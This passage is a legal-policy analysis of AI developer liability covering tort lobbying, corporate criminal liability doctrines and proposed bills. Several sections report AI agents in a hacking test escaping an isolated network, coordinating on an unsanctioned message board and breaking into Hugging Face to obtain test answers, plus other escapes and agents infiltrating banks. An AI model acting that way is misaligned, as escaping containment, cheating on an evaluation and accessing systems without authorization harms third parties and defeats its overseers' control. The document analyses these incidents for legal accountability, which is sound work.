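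A company that cared most about this would want rules that only a public body could enforce, and a role in writing them. Senator Josh Hawley accused AI executives of something similar at a hearing on 30 September 2026, saying they wanted an exemption from antitrust law and a role in writing their own regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal covered preemption in far more detail than how to measure a model's danger or who would assess it.

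However, OpenAI also opposed having California's attorney general, a public official, enforce SB 1047. The company may care more about avoiding regulation by fifty state governments than lawsuits by private plaintiffs.

Anthropic's framework is stronger evidence against this explanation. It would preserve state common-law claims and rule out immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability for companies that comply with federal rules. In October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state laws, including some of California's, but Congress can replace a state's disclosure rules without changing its tort law.

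Companies have the most control over voluntary promises. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the White House and the industry prefer such promises to hard liability rules. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that a company could stop being "morally bound". An unenforceable pledge is easier for a company to accept than any binding rule, so this preference is little evidence of resistance to liability in particular.

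### Opening the company's files

Developers could resist liability more than reporting rules because a lawsuit gives them less control over what they disclose. They write their own safety reports, and Anthropic's framework would let them redact trade secrets and would exempt their incident reports from public-records requests. In discovery, the other side's lawyers choose what to ask for, and they may find an email in which an engineer raised concerns.

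Companies that feared discovery would support edited disclosure and settle lawsuits before much evidence came out. OpenAI and Anthropic do support edited disclosure, and the defendants in *Garcia* settled before trial. But companies settle for many other reasons, such as legal fees and the risk that a jury will sympathize with the plaintiff.

Anthropic has also proposed that independent evaluators read a developer's unredacted risk reports, test its most capable models and publish their disagreements. This suggests that Anthropic isn't desperate to keep outsiders away from its safety records, but the evaluators would have to protect confidential information and wouldn't be looking for evidence to win a lawsuit. A company is unlikely to cite discovery publicly as its reason for opposing a bill, because that would suggest it had something to hide, so its silence is only weak evidence that discovery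 doesn't worry it.

### A standard that arrives late

In a negligence case, the jury decides after the accident what reasonable care required. A company might reasonably want to know the standard beforehand. Meta's complaint that SB 1047 relied on "standards that don't exist" fits this explanation.

But a company that disliked only this uncertainty would object less to strict liability than to negligence. The evidence suggests that companies object more to strict liability. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 would make developers automatically liable, and Anthropic endorsed a form of negligence liability for catastrophes. Companies must also care about how much they expect to pay.

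### Every user's misuse

A reporting rule covers what the developer does, but tort claims can also arise from what millions of customers do with its models. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who makes much the same argument about electric motors as the California Chamber made about car engines. He says that holding motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use might prevent some guided bombs, but people would also lose blenders and dialysis machines. Anthropic's reply about laptops applies to motors too, because a motor can't be trained to refuse harmful uses.

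Developers who worried mainly about misuse would oppose liability for their customers' crimes but accept it for their own systems' accidents. The Illinois shield doesn't fit this pattern, because it also covered catastrophes that a model caused on its own.

### Models that nobody can recall

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any liability rule would in practice become strict liability for developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer can always protect a closed model better than an open one, so a plaintiff could always argue that the developer should have kept the model closed.

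A court applying negligence should count the lost benefits of open models as part of the burden of not releasing a model openly. A jury looking at an injured person might not give those benefits much weight, though.

This explanation accounts well for why Meta and the AI Alliance objected on behalf of open models, and why Anthropic, which runs its leading models on servers it can control, took a milder view. It does not explain why OpenAI, which mainly sells access to its best models, wanted a shield from liability.

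### Investors and insurers

The Volokh Conspiracy warned in May 2025 that AI companies might be unable to get liability insurance. The richest could cover their own losses, but new competitors might not. Ball describes a similar problem in the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, as well as day-care providers and local governments, found insurance unaffordable or unavailable because tort awards had become so hard to predict.

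We would therefore expect investors and start-ups to object more than the largest companies, which might welcome a burden that falls harder on their rivals. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to SB 1047 fits this pattern, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield fits less well, because OpenAI is one of the largest companies.

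Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that nobody can deploy powerful AI today unless a person or company stands behind it, according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. If he is right, some liability could help developers sell their products to businesses. Abolishing liability would not solve the insurance problem for victims either. Weil and Arnold argue that without liability, insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause, and a company has little reason to insure against losses it will never have to pay.

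### Ball's case against liability for misuse

A company can have selfish reasons for opposing a rule and still be right about it. Ball makes the most detailed public-interest case against using tort law to govern frontier development. When he published his framework, he was a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, though he says the views are his own.

He objects to making developers pay for what their customers do, not to tort law as a whole. He thinks a developer should be liable if a model escapes during a test and starts defrauding strangers, so the food wholesaler could still sue.

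Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones. A power company can be liable if it neglects its lines and they start a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. He argues that these "platform" technologies have such varied uses that making providers liable for misuse would mean making them pay for much of the harm in civilisation.

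He thinks intelligence is an even broader case, because people need it for everything they do. He imagines a world of apes where somebody finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and starts selling the water. If the seller were liable for every foreseeable misuse, their liability would be unlimited.

The comparison works best as an argument against strict liability, because a developer that took reasonable precautions would not be negligent even if the misuse was foreseeable. It is also loose, since a chatbot may write a fraudster's words, while a phone company only carries them. Ball notes that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, which makes them a poor precedent for removing liability without replacing it.

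His practical objections are harder to dismiss:

- The federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries delivers about 85% of its money to victims, compared with about half in tort cases.
- Juries can award very different sums for similar harms.
- Plaintiffs have a reason to sue whoever is richest. A Chinese start-up built the AI agent Manus using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If the agent had hurt someone, Ball thinks Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whether or not it was most to blame.
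- A single bad ruling could delay American AI development by months during a race with China.

Cullen, a commenter on Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, replied that legal costs also keep injured people from suing, and probably hurt them more than they hurt a developer. He would make lawsuits cheaper, possibly with the help of AI lawyers, rather than stop people from bringing them. Without compensation, the victim of a careless developer bears the whole loss, even though the developer could have prevented it more easily.

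Another commenter, apparently Weil, said that misuse is complicated but that developers should not be "totally off the hook", particularly when the user can't pay. On that view, suing the richest defendant is partly a way to make sure somebody compensates the victim. Such a suit is fair only if the defendant did something wrong, and a court would still have to decide whether Anthropic did.

### Contracts in place of lawsuits

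Ball would like contracts to settle more of these disputes. In his newsletter he imagines AI systems negotiating the terms for each business that uses an agent. A florist might be promised generous compensation if the agent made a mistake, while a hospital would have to bear more of the risk. The contract could also provide for payments to third parties, and the developer would be shielded from tort claims.

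This could work well between a developer and a customer who both understand the risks. It would be quicker than a lawsuit, and the customer would know in advance what it could recover. But the food wholesaler never signed a contract. Cullen pointed out that what a bystander would accept in a contract depends on what they could win without one. If the law gave the wholesaler no right to sue, the developer would have little reason to offer it anything.

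Ball replied that contracts can deal with some harms to third parties, that the remaining cases are probably rare, and that contract and tort can coexist. He also accepted that his proposal would not by itself deal with catastrophes, such as a pandemic that a drug company's AI scientist starts by accident.

Competition may not produce the generous terms he hopes for, either. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A large customer might negotiate better terms, but a small business such as a florist probably couldn't.

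### Certification in exchange for protection

Under Ball's more developed proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join. In exchange, a certified developer would be protected from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for accidents with models it was using itself, and for breaking other laws, such as consumer protection laws.

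To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence. Every developer it had certified would then lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong.

Under these rules, the families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting would lose their negligence claim and have to prove at least gross negligence if OpenAI were certified and a court treated the shooter's use of ChatGPT as misuse. The families might succeed if OpenAI's leaders did overrule staff who saw an imminent danger, but a family that could prove only ordinary carelessness would get nothing.

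Ball suggests a version that would give full protection only for smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Above that level, developers might have only a presumption that they took reasonable care, or no protection at all. This is almost the reverse of the Illinois shield, which started at $1 billion.

The certifier would have to be very good, because a certified developer would have less reason to look for safety measures beyond the standard. A government worried about competition with China might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence if several leading developers shared that certifier, because revocation would expose all of them to lawsuits at once.

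Ball also proposed protecting companies from liability if they meet industry best practices. Cullen objected that juries, which can now find an industry's standard too low, would lose that power. He thought a binding standard set by the companies themselves would probably be a rubber stamp, and that one with public oversight looked much better.

Certification would be voluntary, so if developers signed up for demanding annual audits to gain protection from misuse claims, that would be good evidence that they mind those claims more than the audits. It would not show how they felt about liability for their own accidents.

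### Frazier's case for waiting

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, accepts that lawsuits such as *Garcia* are warranted. But he argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that it is too early to regulate AI mainly through tort law. He says people haven't yet agreed on what to expect from AI or what precautions its makers should take, and that a judge with little technical knowledge could shape the industry in ways nobody intended.

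He doesn't think states can easily solve this by passing laws. Legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills when he wrote, many attorneys general lack specialised staff, and there are too few qualified auditors. A large developer can pay lawyers to follow dozens of state laws, but a small one may not be able to. Even companies that comply might produce paperwork instead of safer models. He wants Congress to set uniform rules.

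Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, because a court, unlike a regulator, can wait until someone is harmed. He shares Frazier's doubts about negligence but favors strict liability instead.

He also thinks strict liability would spare developers from following fifty different sets of rules, because in every state they would need to make their systems safe enough to be worth the damages they might owe. Even negligence law has the same basic elements in every state. This is a good but incomplete answer to the worry about compliance, because states have different limits on damages and different defences, so a developer would still need lawyers to estimate what it might owe.

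Liability could be easier or harder on small firms than other rules. A careful start-up pays no damages unless it harms someone, whereas it has to pay for reports and audits before it has earned much. But one lawsuit could put it out of business, and insurance may be hard to buy.

Frazier's preferred remedy requires Congress to act. When Frazier wrote, the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, and Weil warned that it would remove state accountability without replacing it. Weil would accept federal liability rules, so he and Frazier disagree mainly about whether people should be able to sue before Congress acts, and less about who should make the law.

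### What opposition shows about effectiveness

Hawley predicted at the September hearing that developers would give more attention to training if they were liable for what their agents did. A company's lobbying against liability wouldn't confirm this, because it would show only that the company expects the rule to burden it.

For the agent service with $2 billion of possible damage, strict liability costs the developer $26 million a year in precautions and expected damages. The developer would save all of that if it persuaded legislators to abolish liability. If courts instead made it pay an average of $26 million a year regardless of how careful it was, it would spend nothing on precautions but would have the same reason to lobby.

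A developer's support for a liability rule also doesn't necessarily mean that the rule is weak. A developer that already takes the $10 million precaution loses nothing under a negligence rule that requires it, and gains if careless rivals have to start taking it too. Such a developer might support a rule that made the whole industry safer.

The changes a company asks for can help show why it opposes liability. A company that fears arbitrary verdicts could ask for expert courts, clearer standards or cheaper trials. The Illinois shield was closer to immunity, because a developer could have earned it with a weak safety protocol. That is some evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but not of whether liability would have made its models safer.

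Ball doubts that liability would do much about the largest risks, because he thinks managers tend to ignore extreme losses rather than pay to prevent them. Yet OpenAI supported a bill that dealt only with extreme losses, so someone there must have considered them. Lobbying is far cheaper than safety work, though, and a company may lobby about such losses without doing more to prevent them. Cullen is also sceptical that negligence can manage these risks well, but he considers price signals such as liability to be among the better tools society has.

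### Why criminal liability may draw less lobbying

Executives have more reason to fear criminal law than tort law, because shareholders and insurers pay most damages, but executives must serve any prison sentence themselves.

Developers may think a criminal conviction is too unlikely to worry about, because prosecutors have to prove so much. A company can also negotiate with a prosecutor, who may decide to drop the case, whereas under tort liability it would have to deal separately with thousands of injured people. Or companies may have had nothing to lobby against, because legislators hadn't proposed new crimes for causing harm with AI.

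The objections to SB 1047's perjury provision support the second explanation. That was one small provision, but the reaction suggests companies do respond when a bill mentions criminal penalties.

A better test of whether liability draws more resistance began in October 2026, when Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that would create criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Murphy said it would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or "face prison time". The same month, Representative Lori Trahan proposed making it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

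If companies fight Trahan's bill harder than the senators' bill, that would be evidence that they mind lawsuits more than prosecution. If they ignore both, they may just expect the bills to fail, since President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

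## How a developer could be convicted under existing criminal law

Prosecutors can charge a frontier developer with existing crimes, such as computer intrusion and manslaughter. This is difficult because they usually have to find someone at the company who committed the crime.

### How a company becomes guilty

Criminal law attributes employees' acts and states of mind to their company because a company has no mind of its own. The federal rule comes from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which prosecutors charged the railroad and its assistant traffic manager over illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a corporation could be guilty of an employee's crime, because corporations act only through their agents. According to Just Security, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to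 benefit the company.

A company can be guilty of an employee's crime even if it told the employee not to commit it. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent ignored his instructions and threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local trade association. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the company's conviction.

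Prosecutors can sometimes prove what a company knew by combining what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed this when a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals. If five engineers each noticed a different sign that AI agents were escaping from a test, a prosecutor could argue that their employer knew of all five. Courts have been much less willing to find that a company intended something that none of its employees intended.

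English law has traditionally made it harder to convict large companies. For most serious crimes, the guilty person had to be part of the company's "directing mind and will", which usually meant a director or someone close to the board. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of one supermarket was too junior. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed this rule for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits one of them while acting within their authority. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the new rule to all crimes. A developer's head of model testing might count as a senior manager, but an engineer who set up one test probably wouldn't.

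### When no employee did it

If one of a developer's engineers broke into a food wholesaler's servers to finish a work assignment faster, the engineer could be guilty, and so could the developer, because the engineer's crime could be attributed to it. If an AI agent did the same thing, there might be no employee's crime to attribute to the developer, because an agent is not an employee and no court has recognised one as having a state of mind.

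In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis warned that companies would become increasingly immune from civil and criminal liability as they transferred decisions from employees to algorithms. His examples of such decisions, in a 2019 post for Oxford Law Blogs, include approving loans, setting prices and trading shares.

At a Senate hearing in 2026, another law professor, Paul Ohm, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on what happened at OpenAI that summer. He said the result would read like an indictment that included a confession, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

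However, a person who deliberately uses software to commit a crime can't escape criminal liability by blaming the software. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers. The program needed no further instructions from him, but he had released it to get into other people's computers.

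Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm advisory, applies this reasoning to AI agents. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the user's intent is enough. If the user gives a capable agent a vague goal and it hacks someone to achieve it, a court may ask how foreseeable the hack was. Prosecution is hardest when neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected the intrusion.

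Civil courts have already held companies responsible for what their AI systems do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity, and held the airline liable for the chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a U.S. judge ordered Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from entering customers' Amazon accounts, although the order is on hold during an appeal. Neither decision helps a prosecutor much, because the tribunal only had to find carelessness, and Perplexity intended its agent to log in to Amazon.

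### Recklessness by the people in charge

A prosecutor can instead look for a guilty person among those who trained, released or ran the system. In Indiana's failed case over the Pinto fire, prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and chose to save money.

In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the evidence of recklessness was stronger. Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour in her San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had threatened or attacked people and other animals about 30 times before. People had told her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted she was not strong enough to control them. The California Supreme Court held that she could be guilty of murder if she knew she was endangering someone's life, even if she did not think a death was highly probable.

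Just Security suggests that a developer might be guilty on similar facts. It would have to receive repeated, credible warnings that its model was contributing to a specific and imminent harm, and still refuse to add feasible, widely recognised safeguards. Knowing in general that someone might misuse the model would not be enough.

Some crimes require only criminal negligence, which means a gross departure from reasonable care. A person can be criminally negligent without noticing the danger. In many states, criminal negligence is enough for involuntary manslaughter. A developer that skipped every standard safety test might be guilty if its model then caused a death. But frontier developers have few settled standards, and a prosecutor would have to prove a gross departure from them beyond reasonable doubt. Manslaughter also requires a death, so the charge would not apply in the food wholesaler's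 case.

### Helping a user commit a crime

When a user commits a crime, prosecutors could charge the developer with aiding and abetting it. Under federal law, they would have to show that someone at the company deliberately did something to help and wanted the crime to succeed.

Just Security compares the prosecutions of Backpage executives and of FedEx. Staff at Backpage, a website known for prostitution advertisements, removed explicit wording from advertisements before publishing them and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's own moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. Prosecutors dropped their case against FedEx, which had given illegal online pharmacies the same delivery service as everyone else, allegedly despite warnings from federal agencies and Congress. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

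The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of civil claims in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It held that a company does not aid terrorism merely by providing a general service that it knows terrorists use. In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then running the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that developers of "neutral tools" generally should not be responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets, but added that the law is technology neutral.

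A chatbot developer resembles FedEx in that it offers everyone the same service. But a chatbot can give help as specific as Backpage's staff did, such as editing a fraudster's email line by line. At Backpage, though, people did the editing and knew what it was for. A developer would be in a similar position if it removed a model's safeguards to sell the model to fraudsters.

### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

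Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty without doing or knowing anything wrong. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a drug company had shipped mislabelled and adulterated medicines. The jury convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, but not the company. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the food and drug law protected people who could not protect themselves, and he stood "in responsible relation to a public danger".

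The Court explained the rule further in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about them. He passed the problem to his subordinates, but inspectors found more evidence of rats a few months later. The Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent a violation would have a defence.

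This doctrine would suit frontier AI, where a chief executive may decide when to release a model but leave the testing to others. But it applies only to crimes that don't require a guilty mind, such as shipping adulterated food. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires intent, so a court could not convict a chief executive under it merely for being in charge.

The doctrine might already apply to some medical AI. Software intended to diagnose or treat illness can count as a medical device under federal food and drug law. If a company sold such software illegally, prosecutors could charge the executive responsible. A general-purpose chatbot that answers medical questions is much less likely to qualify as a medical device.

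### Diamantis's proposal

Diamantis would let courts attribute an AI system's conduct to the company that uses it. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, he borrows the philosophical theory that a person's mind can include tools that help them think, such as a calculator or a Rolodex. He argues that a company's mind can likewise include its algorithms.

His later article, *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022), is easier to turn into a legal test. He says that a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it, and that the company should be liable for any criminal or civil harm the algorithm causes as if a human employee had caused it.

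OpenAI's agents would probably pass this test while they were working on the company's computers. OpenAI chose their task, could switch them off and wanted the results. It might argue that it lost control when they escaped, but an employee's disobedience doesn't end the employment relationship.

The prosecutor would still have to show that a human employee who behaved the same way would have been acting within the scope of the job. Above the Law, a legal news site, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", a public test of hacking ability. This explanation makes the models look like an employee who breaks the rules to complete a task for the company, as in the Hilton case. OpenAI would answer that a stolen solution ruins the test and doesn't benefit the company.

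The court would also need a way to decide what an algorithm knew or intended. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of what a company knows when it stores and retrieves information through AI systems, so that auditors can produce evidence for a court. These measures could help show that a warning was available to the company, but intent is harder to measure. Messages between AI agents might be good evidence of a plan, but lawyers would disagree about whether a plan written by a model amounts to a guilty mind.

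One objection is that a company could be convicted under the proposal even if everyone there had been careful. American law already allows a company to be convicted when an employee breaks clear rules, but then at least one person is to blame. Judges are also reluctant to stretch criminal statutes beyond their wording, so a legislature would probably have to adopt the proposal. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, as doubting that courts are ready to find intent in anything that isn't human.

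### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how the company had reduced the models' safeguards and placed them in an isolated network with one link to outside software. On 9 July the models found a weakness in that software and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

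METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

According to the Vietnamese news report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (SGGP), Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and accessed five customer datasets.

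Two CFAA offences come closest to these facts. Both require intentional access without authorization. One also requires the intruder to obtain information, and the other to recklessly cause damage. The table applies each offence's elements to OpenAI.

| Element | What happened | Difficulty for a prosecutor |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The statute covers companies | None, if OpenAI is the defendant |
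| Access to a protected computer | Agents entered servers connected to the internet | Whether the agents' access counts as OpenAI's |
| No authorization | Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test | None |
| Intent to access | OpenAI's staff told the agents to attack test systems | No sign that anyone meant them to enter Hugging Face |
| Information obtained | The agents accessed five customer datasets | Probably small |
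| Reckless damage | The agents compromised working systems | Copying data may not count, because damage means impairing data or a system |

A prosecutor could probably prove most of these elements, but probably not intent. Johnson reports that no human at OpenAI directed or suggested the attack. He also cites Justice Department guidance requiring prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit in the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current statute.

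Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about a prosecution. They argue that OpenAI may have been reckless when it gave capable hacking models a link to the outside world and reduced their safeguards. But under the statute, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

The two cited cases don't fill this gap. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case, the carmaker deliberately sent a software update to its customers' cars but did not mean to damage them.

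An analogy with murder would not help a prosecutor. Someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder, because the law transfers the intent from the first victim to the second. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack systems that the company was allowed to attack, so there was no criminal intent to transfer.

Willful blindness might be another way to prove knowledge. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that a defendant is willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a civil suit from November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of earlier escapes in the weeks before the attack. Deliberately ignoring those signs could be willful blindness, but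 merely missing them would be carelessness. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that California had singled it out for a problem all the major AI companies face, according to *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian news report from tv3.lt. This argument may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but it also makes the danger look well known.

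In similar tests, Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left some test systems connected to the internet. Its staff had told the models they had no internet access, which makes it even harder to argue that anyone intended the intrusions.

### State law and later incidents

California has its own computer crime law, section 502 of the state's Penal Code, which also allows civil suits. It applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. Because it covers causing access, it could fit an AI agent's developer better than the federal statute does, but the developer must still act knowingly.

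The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI under section 502, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. The suit relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". That law applies to civil claims, so a prosecutor would still have to prove what OpenAI knew. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". Hugging Face said in July that it did not plan legal action for the time being.

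Knowledge should be easier to prove in later incidents. Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, told Johnson that only the company responsible for the first such attack could say it didn't know its models might behave that way. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorized activity by early October 2026.

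Knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from intending a particular intrusion. Suppose a developer knows that agents break out in one test run in 1,000, and it carries out 10,000 runs. It should expect about ten escapes, even though any given run will probably be safe. The same question arises when a construction company starts a project so large that somebody will almost certainly die on it. Courts don't normally find that the company intended the death, though it may be guilty of manslaughter if it ignored obvious dangers. The CFAA has no crime equivalent to manslaughter for someone who recklessly allows an intrusion.

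Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubted that a criminal case would succeed. He told The Straits Times that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That test is stricter than the usual one for recklessness, which can cover risks well short of certain.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers illegally. As the law firm Alston & Bird points out, the order does not expand the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so prosecutors still have to prove intent.

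Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved any reduction in a model's safeguards and what risks they considered. Such a record could help either side, as in a civil case.

### The Florida State University shooting

Florida is investigating a crime in which a person used a chatbot. Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin in October 2026.

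His ChatGPT records show that in the hours before the shooting he asked when the student union was busiest, how the country would react to a shooting there, and how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. He also asked about suicide.

On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said that ChatGPT had advised the gunman on weapons, ammunition, timing and location, and that a person who had given that advice would face a murder charge. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual information that anyone could find in public sources, and did not encourage anything illegal (Gold, 2026, *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*). After the shooting, the company identified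 an account that it believed was Ikner's and gave the information to the police.

Florida treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal, who is as guilty as the person who carried it out (Newsmax, *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry*, 2026). OpenAI's point about public sources doesn't fully answer this, because a friend who told a gunman when the building would be full could be guilty even if the timetable was on the university's website. But the friend would have to know about the plan and intend to help. ChatGPT is not a person, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI read the conversations before the shooting.

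Uthmeier said his office would examine who "knew what, designed what or should have known what". "Should have known" fits manslaughter better than murder. Florida law includes manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires an utter disregard for other people's safety. The state has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten violence. If these showed that the company knew its chatbot was helping people plan attacks and did nothing, a manslaughter charge would become more plausible. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the chatbot's answers caused the deaths, even though the gunman may have been determined to attack anyway.

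OpenAI may have known more before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, if its employees did warn of imminent violence. But failing to report a dangerous person is usually a crime only if the law requires people to report them, and that shooting took place in Canada.

Florida's criminal investigation continues alongside its civil suit. On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that existing law might not be enough to convict OpenAI, though he may simply want tougher penalties.

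### No charges by December 2026

News reports up to December 2026 mention no criminal charge against OpenAI for the Hugging Face intrusion or the Florida shooting. Alston & Bird knew of no criminal CFAA case about autonomous hacking by AI agents when it published its advisory in July.

The newest investigation is in Arizona, where Attorney General Kris Mayes said on 18 November 2026 that her office was conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She did not name the other companies or the banks, according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She said she was looking at whether there were ongoing violations of state law. If agents entered banks after the summer's attacks had become public, the companies that ran them would find it much harder to say they had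 no warning.

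## Bills that would create new civil claims and new crimes

Legislators can change what a plaintiff or a prosecutor has to prove. By December 2026, members of the U.S. Congress had drafted several bills that would do this for AI, and the European Union had already rewritten its law on defective products.

### The AI LEAD Act

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal products liability claim against AI developers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. A developer would be liable for harm caused by any of the following:

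- carelessness in designing the system, which includes training and testing it
- inadequate warnings about a risk that the developer knew of or should have foreseen
- a broken promise about what the system would do
- a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The last of these, strict liability, would apply even if the developer had "exercised all possible care" and the victim had never bought anything from it.

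A plaintiff who alleges careless design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill doesn't expressly extend this requirement to strict liability claims, so plaintiffs might avoid it by bringing those instead. Courts could still impose it when deciding what counts as a defect. The bill also includes a version of the malfunction doctrine.

Its unusually broad definition of harm covers financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, as well as injury and property damage. The owner of a restaurant that relied on the food wholesaler could therefore claim for a lost evening's sales despite the economic loss rule. Thousands of shopkeepers could likewise claim for lost sales if an AI agent brought down a payment network. Courts would have to use proximate cause to limit such claims.

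The wholesaler itself might have no claim. The bill allows suits by attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. It defines a "person" to include a corporation, but it doesn't say that a corporation can sue. A court might allow corporations to sue anyway, since the heading of the main section mentions harm to a "business or consumer". The wholesaler's claim could still fail, because the bill requires a defect at the time of "sale or distribution", and the agent that spoiled its food was still in testing.

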